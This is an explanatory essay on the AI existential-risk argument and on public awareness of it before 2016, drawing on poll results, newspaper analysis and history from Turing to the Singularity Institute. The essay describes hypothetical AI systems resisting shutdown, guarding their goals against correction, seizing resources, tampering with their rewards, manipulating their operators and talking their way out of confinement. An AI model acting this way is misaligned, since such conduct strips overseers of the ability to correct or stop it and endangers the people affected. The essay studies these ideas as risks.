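# Public awareness of AI existential risk before 2016, and the problem of publicising a technical safety issue

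## What is AI existential risk, and what counts as knowing about it?

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Until about 2014, a few philosophers, programmers and computer scientists argued about it, mostly with one another, and most other people knew of machine revolt only from films. The idea reached the news in 2014 and 2015. It is hard to say whether the public then "knew about" the risk, because people can fear machines for reasons that have little to do with the researchers' concerns.

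Nick Bostrom (2009), the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, called a disaster existential if it would either end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People could survive the second kind. Researchers also worried about AI causing unemployment, loss of privacy and autonomous weapons, but these risks are not existential in the sense used here unless they lead to one of those two outcomes.

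Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. A superintelligence is far more capable. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined it as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was not a superintelligence because it was good only at chess. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise from AGI to superintelligence, in which a system that can do AI research designs a better system, which then designs an even better one. Bostrom thought this rise might take days rather than years.

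Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Until about 2014, researchers called work on it "Friendly AI". Solving it would not be enough, because the makers might intend something bad. Bostrom listed a superintelligence that serves only its creators as a separate risk.

### The argument as it stood in 2014

The argument assumes little about what intelligence is. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture to AI researchers, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used "intelligent system" to mean one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. This applied whatever the goal was, and whether the programmers had used neural networks or theorem provers. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, described the concern as "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to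 make high-quality decisions", in a comment that FHI republished.

An AI system that is good at making decisions is a problem if its goal is bad, and good goals are hard to write down. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) repeats an example from Russell's textbook, in which designers who want a clean floor give a robot vacuum cleaner the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its dirt container, it will dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up and dump it again.

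*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) gives the general form. When a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it will often push the other variables to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. Suppose 100 units of a resource are divided between x, which the objective rewards, and y, which its designers forgot. The maximum is at x = 100 and y = 0, although nobody asked for y to be destroyed. This does not always happen, because a forgotten variable that does not compete with x for anything can stay where it is. But the things people need in order to live, such as land and energy, have many other uses.

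Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a system's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be, which he called the orthogonality thesis. This answers the natural objection that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see that its goal was stupid. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill does not determine the end. As Bostrom noted, the thesis is about what is logically possible. It does not give a probability that a real project would end up with a harmful goal. That part of the case for AI risk rests on how hard goals are to specify.

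A system may resist shutdown as a means to its goal, even if the goal does not include survival. Omohundro's example was a robot that plays chess. It can't win games once it is switched off, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by the standard of its goal. Suppose the robot estimates that it will win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if it is switched off, and that the chance of shutdown is 10 per cent. Its expected total is 900 wins. An action that cuts the chance of shutdown to 1 per cent raises that total to 990, so a robot that maximises wins will take the action unless doing so loses it at least 90 wins in some other way.

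The same reasoning applies to money, energy, raw materials and computing power, which help with nearly any goal. A chess-playing robot also has reason to protect its goal, since it will win fewer games of chess if people reprogram it to play draughts. This makes "we can correct it later" less reassuring than it sounds. Bostrom called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. He qualified it, writing that it holds for a wide range of goals and situations, and that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile.

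He also disliked Omohundro's name for these tendencies, "basic AI drives", because "drive" suggests a human psychological urge. The complaint was fair, since Omohundro had told his Memphis audience that the robot would act like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". That comparison is memorable, but it suggests the human motives that the argument was supposed to do without.

### The paperclip maximiser

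Bostrom's 2003 paper also contains the example that most people now associate with the subject. In it, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake and builds a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom described only the beginning and end of the story, in a few lines, and his later paper explains how one leads to the other.

While the system is weak, cooperation is the best way to get paperclips, so it runs the factory well and its owners are pleased. As its abilities grow, it can carry out more plans. It acquires steel, along with the money and machinery to get more, and improves its own software, because all of this helps it make more paperclips. Its owners might one day switch it off or give it another goal, and either would mean fewer paperclips, so it acts to prevent both. Once it can do better without people than with them, its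 behaviour changes abruptly, though its goal has stayed the same. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. People die because they might interfere, and because their bodies and their planet are made of material it can use.

A more modest goal does not obviously help. Bostrom considered a system whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it really had made 32 and that each met the specification, as long as nothing else served its goal better.

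According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build an AI to maximize them and because the goal carries little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. That keeps attention on the logic, but it also makes the example easy to laugh at, and a listener who takes it as a literal prediction has misunderstood it.

Critics at the time mostly doubted that a machine could become as powerful as it does in the story. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reported several such doubts. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills with no single place to improve them all, so one project could not get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology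 speeds up its progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, suspected that exponentially growing complexity might limit any intelligence, human or artificial. In 2009, as Russell and colleagues acknowledge, a panel of the main professional society for AI had already expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, though it wanted more research on the question.

These doubts are about speed and whether one system could overpower everybody else. They don't challenge the examples of the vacuum cleaner and the chess robot. If Hanson is right, badly directed systems would probably arrive gradually and keep one another in check, and people would have time to learn from the early failures. That would be a real safety problem, but perhaps not an existential one, and much of the disagreement among people who understood the argument is about this difference.

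Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, made a different objection in *The Myth Of AI*, an essay on Edge, the online forum where Russell's comment also appeared. He imagined cheap flying drones that kill people, and asked whether it mattered if teenagers, terrorists or an AI program sent them. The drone does the harm, he argued, so society has to control drones, and talk of autonomous algorithms distracts from that. This argument is hard to fault for the programs of 2014, but it assumes that people will always decide which devices a program can reach. Omohundro and Bostrom were describing systems for which gaining control of devices would be a useful step towards their goals.

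### A technical fault that nobody had yet seen

People who made this argument saw an engineering problem in how programmers specify goals and how systems learn them. Russell and colleagues separate verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). Mathematical proof can help with verification, but it cannot show that the designers of the vacuum cleaner asked for the wrong thing, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check the request against.

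Letting a system learn its goal from rewards creates a different problem, because the system may tamper with the rewards. Omohundro pointed out that a chess robot will keep a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can change the number directly instead of playing chess. Russell and colleagues expected very capable learning systems to try to manipulate their reward signals in a similar way.

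Soares and Fallenstein (2014) proposed research as the remedy. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, they set out a programme for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make an agent cooperate when its programmers want to fix mistakes they find. Most of the proposed work was mathematics, on topics such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains it.

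There was little evidence from real machines. The most striking case in the MIRI programme is a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. They used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects designs, to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm used the tracks of the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It met its target in a way its designers did not foresee, but it did not resist shutdown or gather resources. By 2015 no deployed system had shown the dangerous behaviour that the argument predicts. Fallenstein (2015), in *Beneficial Smarter-than-human Intelligence*, conceded to a meeting of American physicists that human-level machine intelligence was "still in the domain of futurism".

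Russell and colleagues answered this kind of doubt by comparing safety research to home insurance. People insure their homes without thinking a fire is likely, and a non-negligible chance of trouble is likewise enough to justify a modest research budget. This seems a sound case for funding a few dozen researchers, but it was awkward to publicise because there was no accident to photograph and ordinary readers could do nothing to help with the remedy.

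The AI of the time did not make the danger visible either. Between 2012 and 2015 deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, had its first widely noticed successes, mainly in recognising images and speech. Russell and colleagues also listed progress in self-driving vehicles, machine translation, walking robots and question answering, and called all of these "component tasks". Each system did little beyond its own task, and in 2014 none of these products showed signs of scheming to stay switched on. Lanier stressed how much they depended on people. Translation services, for example, had to collect fresh examples every day from the work of millions of human translators to keep up with slang and current events.

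### Three senses of awareness

"Public awareness" of this risk can mean at least three things. The weakest is name recognition, which means having heard of AI or heard that somebody is warning about it. The second is a general fear that machines may harm or replace humanity, without knowledge of any particular argument. The strongest is knowledge of the argument, which means being able to say why a capable system with the wrong goal would be dangerous even without malice.

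A person can have the second kind of awareness without any of the third. Suppose a woman has seen *The Terminator*, in which a military computer network turns on humanity, and sincerely fears that something like it will happen in her grandchildren's lifetime. She thinks a chess program could never be dangerous, because it has no weapons and hates nobody. She would keep AI out of the army and forbid anyone to build a machine with feelings. Those rules may have merit, but neither would stop the vacuum cleaner from dumping its dirt.

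Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI told a conference in New York that AI run amok would probably look less like the Terminator and more like the broom that Mickey Mouse brings to life, which keeps fetching water long after the floor has flooded (Conn, 2016, *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence*). Someone who can explain what went wrong with the broom understands most of the argument, even if they have never heard the word "alignment".

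A person can know the argument without accepting it. Hanson and Bengio, for example, knew it and thought parts of it wrong. Understanding it also doesn't take mathematics, though the research may. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood why the chess robot would avoid shutdown and explained it to his friends, while adults at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object. Omohundro was an advocate describing his own nephew, so the anecdote is weak evidence, but the inference is short, and difficulty alone is a poor explanation for how few people had made it by 2014.

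The sections below depend on distinguishing these senses. A poll on whether intelligent machines threaten humanity measures fear, and it records the same "yes" from the woman who saw *The Terminator* and from Omohundro's nephew.

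## What did the public know and fear by 2015?

Pollsters rarely asked about AI before 2015. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of 45 high-quality surveys of Americans, has only one entry from before 2017. Monmouth University conducted that poll by telephone from 30 March to 2 April 2015, while warnings about AI were in the news. It surveyed 1,005 adults, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. The poll is the best single source on the public at that time because it covers both what people had heard about AI and what they feared.

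### The Monmouth poll

Seventy per cent of respondents had heard the term "artificial intelligence" or "A.I.", including 86% of college graduates and 59% of people with a high school education or less. The interviewers then explained that AI meant computers' ability to carry out decision-making and thought processes similar to those of humans, and asked how much people had read or heard about recent developments. Fifty-three per cent said they had read or heard a little, 35% nothing at all, and only 12% a lot.

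Near the end of the interview, interviewers asked American adults how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen per cent were very worried, 28% somewhat worried, 28% not too worried and 27% not at all worried. In total, 44% were very or somewhat worried.

Worry fell steeply with education, from 54% among people with a high school education or less to 45% among those with some college and 28% among graduates. The published tables do not give the size of these groups, but even if the top and bottom groups had only 250 people each, the margin of error on the 26-point difference between them would be about 8 points. Worry also fell with reliance on technology, from 56% of those who did not rely on it at all to 36% of those who relied on it a great deal. Education probably accounts for part of this, since graduates were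 twice as likely as the least educated group to rely on computers a great deal.

It is tempting to conclude that people feared AI because they knew little about it. But the poll also measured directly how much people had heard, and there the pattern disappears. The 95% margin of error for a share p in a random sample of n people is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives the last column here:

| Heard about recent AI developments | People (approx.) | Very worried | Somewhat worried | Worried in total | Margin (points) |
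|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 121 | 19% | 25% | 44% | ±9 |
| A little | 533 | 14% | 28% | 42% | ±4 |
| Nothing at all | 352 | 19% | 28% | 47% | ±5 |

The combined margin of error for comparing people who had heard a lot with those who had heard nothing is √(9² + 5²), or about 10 points. In the sample, those who had heard a lot were 3 points less worried, so the true difference could have been anywhere from 13 points less worried to 7 points more worried. Monmouth's summary, that there were "no substantial differences" by how much people had heard, fairly describes the table. It is not evidence that hearing about AI had no effect, because the sample was too small to reveal a moderate one.

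People who had heard a lot may have been more divided. Thirty-five per cent of them were not at all worried, compared with 25% of those who had heard a little, while the share who were very worried was also slightly higher. But the 10-point gap is only just larger than its margin of error, and with this many subgroups, a gap like that is to be expected somewhere by chance.

The 44% may be too high. Before asking about extinction, the interviewers had asked whether machines that think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy (72% said yes), whether they would hurt people's quality of life (54% said yes), and whether five particular uses of AI were good ideas, including armed military drones that "decide which buildings to attack". These questions may have led people to report more worry than they would have if asked about extinction first. Monmouth reported no comparison group that heard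 the extinction question first, so the size of any such effect is unknown. Naming the danger may also have raised the figure, since YouGov concluded from later American polls that mentioning a possible cause of extinction makes people more likely to say it concerns them.

One question avoids most of this problem because it came before the questions on jobs and drones. It asked what would happen to society if computer scientists really managed to develop computers with AI. Forty-two per cent expected more harm than good, 11% more good than harm, and 43% equal amounts of each. The polling firm Cambridge Reports had asked Americans the same question in 1987. Monmouth reports that 39% then expected more harm, 20% more good and 29% equal amounts.

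Monmouth rightly called the 2015 answers slightly more pessimistic, but the share expecting more harm than good rose only from 39% to 42%, which is within the margin of error of the 2015 poll alone. The share of optimists changed more clearly, nearly halving, while the share expecting equal harm and good grew by 14 points. The three answers add up to 88% in 1987 and 96% in 2015, so more people also had an opinion. Two polls 28 years apart can't show when these changes happened, but about four in ten Americans already expected AI to do more harm than good in 1987, long before MIRI or FHI existed. Researchers who began to warn the public in 2014 were addressing people who had, for their own reasons, been uneasy about AI for a generation.

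### Other surveys of the time

When surveys named AI as a danger, about a third of respondents agreed. In December 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI could end the human race, and YouGov asked Americans that month whether they agreed with his prediction. YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead* reports that 27% said AI probably would lead to the end of humanity and 50% said it probably would not.

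The people who disagreed with Hawking did not generally think AI was impossible. In the same poll, 78% thought it at least somewhat likely that scientists would one day develop full AI, and 68% thought it at least somewhat likely in their own lifetime. Many Americans therefore expected machines that could think like people but did not expect those machines to kill them. The researchers' argument challenges this combination of beliefs, but YouGov did not ask respondents why they held it.

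In this poll, 38% of under-30s thought AI would probably end humanity, compared with 17% of over-65s. In Monmouth's poll four months later, the oldest group was the most worried, at 49% compared with 42% of those under 35, though that difference is within the margin of error. The two questions were different, since a person can worry about something that probably won't happen. But the results are too inconsistent to support attributing fear of AI in 2015 to any one generation.

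In a February 2016 telephone poll of 1,021 American adults, 30% chose artificial intelligence as a greater threat to humanity than human intelligence, and about two-thirds chose human intelligence (CBS News, *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll*, 2016). In Britain, 36% of respondents to a British Science Association survey released in March 2016 thought AI threatened the long-term survival of humanity (Robohub, *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings*, 2016).

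Far fewer people chose AI when they had to weigh it against other dangers. In September 2016 YouGov asked British adults to choose up to three likeliest causes of human extinction. The leading answers were nuclear war (38%), climate change (31%), a pandemic (27%) and a meteor strike (26%), according to YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most*. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) gives the figure for robots and AI as 5%. YouGov had also done the fieldwork for the British Science Association's survey, as Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) noted. That survey, conducted in the same country six months earlier, got 36% with a different question.

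These results are compatible, because a person can agree that AI is a threat and still think three other things are more likely to wipe out humanity. But the 5% is a better guide to what people would have done about it. In the September poll, about three-quarters of Britons wanted the government to have contingency plans for nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic, and more than half wanted plans for the death of bees. Only 27% wanted plans for robots and AI, a figure inferred from YouGov's report of a 37-point rise to 64% by 2023.

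An American poll from early 2015 suggests that even pollsters seldom thought of AI as a threat to civilisation. YouGov's *Republicans are particularly confident in their ability to survive an apocalypse* reports that 28% of Americans thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of the end of civilisation, while 16% chose climate change and another 16% chose judgement day. The full list of answers, in YourTango's *How The World Is Most Likely To End, According To Americans*, included zombies (2%) and an alien invasion (1%), but not robots or AI. Anyone who thought AI was the most likely cause would have had to choose "something else". Only 8% did, so at most 8% held that view, and probably far fewer.

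In the widest comparison, Chapman University's *America's Top Fears 2015*, 1,541 American adults rated how much they feared each of 88 things. Twenty-two per cent were afraid or very afraid of artificial intelligence, which put it level with break-ins in about fortieth place. Corruption of government officials came first with 58%. Reptiles (33%) and public speaking (28%) frightened more people than AI. Technology as a whole scored high, but the technological fears near the top were cyber-terrorism and the tracking of personal data by companies and the government.

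Chapman asked separately about robots that make their own decisions, robots that replace workers, AI, and trusting AI to do work. People who feared one of these tended strongly to fear the others, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.85, so the four questions seem to measure a single fear. The survey gives little sign that the public distinguished between losing a job to a robot and losing the planet to a superintelligence, which researchers see as very different problems.

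The main worry within that fear, if there was one, was probably work. More of Chapman's respondents feared robots replacing the workforce (29%) than feared AI itself. In the British survey, 60% expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, while 36% saw a threat to survival. Monmouth's corresponding figures were 72% and 44%. Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their* describes a further analysis of the Chapman data that linked fear of robots to fear of unemployment and to anxiety more generally. The correlation doesn't show which fear came first, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone who reported fear was worried about extinction.

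Most Europeans still viewed robots favourably. Robohub also quotes the European Union's Eurobarometer surveys, in which 70% of Europeans had a generally positive view of robots in 2012 and 64% did in late 2014. Michael Szollosy, who wrote the Robohub article, observed that this 64% and the 36% who saw a threat to humanity "just about accounts for everyone", though he admitted that such comparisons were rough. The two figures cannot be combined this way, because they come from different surveys and a person can like today's robots and still fear what later ones may do. YouGov (2016) asked 5,018 British adults whether the future of AI made them more excited or more afraid, just after a Google program had beaten the world champion at the board game Go. About a third gave each of the three possible answers.

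### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

No pollster repeated a question about AI often enough to show how opinion changed between 1987 and 2015, but newspaper coverage offers indirect evidence. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched the more than 3 million articles the *New York Times* published from January 1986 to mid-2016. They found somewhat more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

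Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then read each paragraph. They rated how closely it related to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future, both on five-point scales, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. Fast and Horvitz discarded paragraphs rated low for relevance, grouped the rest by article, and calculated what share of each year's articles mentioned AI.

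This share fell in the late 1980s, when enthusiasm for AI collapsed, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It began to rise steeply in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz call the cause unclear, but they note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the professional society's 2009 panel on AI's long-term future, which Horvitz had co-chaired. The rise began some five years before Hawking's warning, so the warnings of 2014 and 2015 did not start it.

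Over the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. (The caption to the paper's chart describes the two as "balanced", which makes sense only if it means that the ratio between them stayed about the same.) The ratio is approximate, because the workers agreed only 70% of the time on whether a text was optimistic or pessimistic. Even so, it differs greatly from Monmouth's result, in which people who expected more harm than good outnumbered those who expected more good by nearly four to one.

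Fast and Horvitz wrote that opinion polls supported their finding of more optimism than pessimism, citing the CBS News poll and the British Science Association's survey. They did not cite the Monmouth poll, which found more pessimism than optimism. The difference may be because *Times* readers are not typical Americans, or because people's pessimism came from sources other than the news. Either way, a newspaper archive shows what editors printed and is a poor substitute for polling the public.

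The result most relevant to existential risk concerns the fear of losing control of AI. The share of AI articles that mentioned this fear more than tripled between the 1980s and the years before 2016. Because AI articles had also become more common, a regular reader probably came across it more than three times as often. But it started from almost nothing, and the total over 30 years was only 231 mentions, fewer than eight a year in one of the largest newspapers in the United States.

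Some of those 231 are probably mistakes. Because there were so few cases to count, Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if one of the three workers had applied it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, it caught every true case that any worker had found, but about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two votes removed the errors but lost 41% of the true cases. Such errors couldn't explain a tripling unless they had become much more common over time, but the yearly figures must be shaky.

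The category's broad definition is a more serious limitation. Fast and Horvitz described loss of control as humans losing control of powerful AI systems, and gave as examples Skynet (the computer network in *The Terminator*) and the 2015 film *Ex Machina*. An article explaining why a chess robot would resist shutdown and an article joking about killer robots would both count towards the total. The trend therefore shows that the fear was spreading in print, but not whether the reasoning behind it was spreading too.

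To see whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that contained the words "artificial intelligence". The share of posts about loss of control rose in much the same way. In a check of 100 posts, about 80% of the program's loss-of-control labels were correct. This is some evidence that people were discussing the fear as well as reading about it, though people who posted about AI on Reddit were not representative of the public.

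### Fear without the argument

In Monmouth's poll, 12% of adults had heard a lot about recent AI, and 44% of those were worried, which makes about 5% of all adults. The same calculation gives 22% who were worried and had heard a little, and 16% who were worried and had heard nothing. So out of every 100 worried Americans, about 12 had heard a lot, 51 a little and 37 nothing. Those 37 were probably not worried because of anything Bostrom or Russell had written.

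General fear of machines was therefore common in 2015, at least among people whom a pollster had just reminded of it, and most of it rested on very little information. Almost certainly, few people knew the argument. The 5% who were worried and had heard a lot are a rough upper limit on how many people understood and accepted it. The true number was probably far smaller, since a person could hear a great deal about AI from stories about self-driving cars and voice recognition. The limit is rough because someone might have read one book on superintelligence and nothing about recent products.

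None of these surveys asked people why AI might be dangerous, whether a machine would need to hate people or be conscious in order to harm them, or whether a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster. CBS News came closest by asking whether all devices with AI should have an "off button". Sixty-eight per cent thought this a good idea, 13% thought it unnecessary, and 15% thought it pointless because the machines would just turn themselves back on. Those 15% had reached one of Omohundro's conclusions, but the poll doesn't show how. In the same interview, CBS News asked people where they would take refuge from a robot army, so they are at least as likely to have got the idea from films as from his lectures.

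Pollsters could easily have asked a better question, such as whether a robot built only to play chess might ever become dangerous, and why. People's reasons would have shown whether they knew Omohundro's argument or had only seen *The Terminator*. Nobody asked anything like this before the warnings of 2014, so there is no baseline for measuring how much of the argument the public learned from them.

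## Who was discussing the risk before 2014?

Mathematicians had been talking in public about thinking machines taking control since 1951, long before Cambridge Reports asked Americans in 1987 whether AI would do more harm than good. They spoke on the BBC and wrote for *Science*, and between them they published most of the steps in the argument that Omohundro and Bostrom later made. Very little research followed. The people who eventually organised around the problem met on internet mailing lists, and around 2013 probably only 10 to 20 people worked on it.

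### From Turing to Joy

Alan Turing, who had laid the theoretical foundations of computing in the 1930s, gave two BBC radio talks on intelligent machines in 1951. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes the main passages. On 15 May, Turing said that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people, and that even if people kept it subservient by turning off the power at the right moments, they would feel humbled as a species. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. In his other talk, he said thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

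Turing did not explain why machines would take control or what they would do with it. Gonçalves reads the talks as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals whom Turing hoped machines would one day rival and turn into ordinary people. On this reading, Turing expected such machines and rather looked forward to them.

The second talk was for a Manchester discussion programme, *The '51 Society*. According to the summary of *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, the programme's regular panel included two mathematicians who had worked with Turing on wartime codes. Turing's main public opponent, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, doubted that machines could think. After the two appeared together on the BBC in January 1952, Turing stopped defending the idea in the media.

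Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came much closer to the modern argument. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) was adapted from a lecture he had given to the American Association for the Advancement of Science the previous December. He started with a program that played checkers on IBM computers. It reviewed past games and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, based on which weightings went with wins. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, it could beat its programmer.

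Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines do not fully control them, and that people may not understand what a machine is doing until it has finished. An off switch then helps little, because nobody knows in time to use it. His example, a much less capable version of the paperclip maximiser, was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

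Wiener also imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the scoring rules differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival. He wrote that people should therefore make certain that the goal they give a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". Wiener was describing the alignment problem 43 years before Bostrom's paperclip example, and he used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice and his broom, as Yudkowsky did later. His machines act too fast for people to stop them in time, but he gave no reason why they would resist correction or try to stay switched on.

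A fair number of people must have come across Wiener's warnings. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new* reproduces a newspaper clipping headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". A reader of that headline would have learned to fear machines without learning why, because the danger in the bottle factory example doesn't come from evil. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interviewer asked Wiener whether computers might get the upper hand. He said there was "definitely, that danger", but blamed it on human "intellectual laziness". *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in the business magazine *Fortune*, opened with humanity's old fear that its own devices might destroy it.

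Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, disagreed with Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". This is a good answer to someone who fears a machine with a will of its own, but in the bottle factory the trouble is that the machine does exactly what its owner put in. Omohundro later saw danger in the subsidiary intentions too, since a chess robot can derive the goal of avoiding shutdown from the goal of winning. Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he praised an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed by comparison and regretted Wiener's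 later "obsession with the dangers of automation".

No line of research seems to have grown out of Wiener's article, and even people who shared his concern overlooked it. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012), who was then running the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), compiled a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk. The timeline, which he called incomplete, does not include Wiener. A contributor to LessWrong, the discussion site where Muehlhauser published the timeline, was surprised by how much Wiener's article overlapped with the site's discussions and wrote *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* about it.

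I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines, so that human intelligence "would be left far behind". The machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a book on AI risk, that people who quote this passage usually omit the proviso.

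Good first presented this material to specialists, at a 1962 conference on biological communication and a 1963 meeting of electrical engineers, according to his note on the paper's origins, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. The paper's section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of its roughly fifty pages, and most of the rest deals with memory, meaning and information retrieval.

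Five years later, Good explained why an off switch might fail. As Muehlhauser quotes him, the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and suggest paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should a politician's. He wanted somebody to start an association to study the problem and hoped people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980. Muehlhauser's timeline, which runs to 1993, mentions no such association.

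Good's 1965 paper, which introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1998, in biographical notes for a computing award, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the notes aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat obtained a copy from Good's former assistant after Good died in 2009. For more than a decade, hardly anyone knew that Good had changed his mind.

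Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the subject the name "the Singularity", which its first organisations used. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He chose the name because no existing model of the world would work beyond that event, and he listed human extinction as one possible result. He thought Good had seen the runaway growth but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that a superhuman machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

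Vinge argued that people could not keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One hour for the masters would be about 114 years for the prisoner, who would surely think of some "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. He thought building rules into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would build the unrestricted version. He expected laws to fail for the same reason, even if every government was terrified.

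Vinge wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, and the magazine *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly different version. The essay gave researchers little to do about safety. If nobody can confine the machine or write good rules for it, they can only hope to influence how it arrives, and Vinge suggested research on combining people with computers, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.

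In April 2000, *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could produce self-replicating things that no one could control, and he asked scientists to give up the most dangerous research. The article reached many people who would never have read Good, and it caused a lively public debate. But AI was only part of its subject, and Joy's call to stop dangerous research did not start a research programme.

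### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

Less than four months after Joy's article appeared, three people founded an organisation to build a self-improving AI. They belonged to a small online community of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. The community met mainly on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. According to Muehlhauser, members proposed many ideas there that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. But the subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so the public could not have learned from them.

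Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote the first version of the essay *Staring into the Singularity* in 1996, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On New Year's Day 2000 he sent *The Plan to Singularity* to three mailing lists, and SL4, a list for discussing superintelligence and existential risk, opened the following month. On 27 July he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

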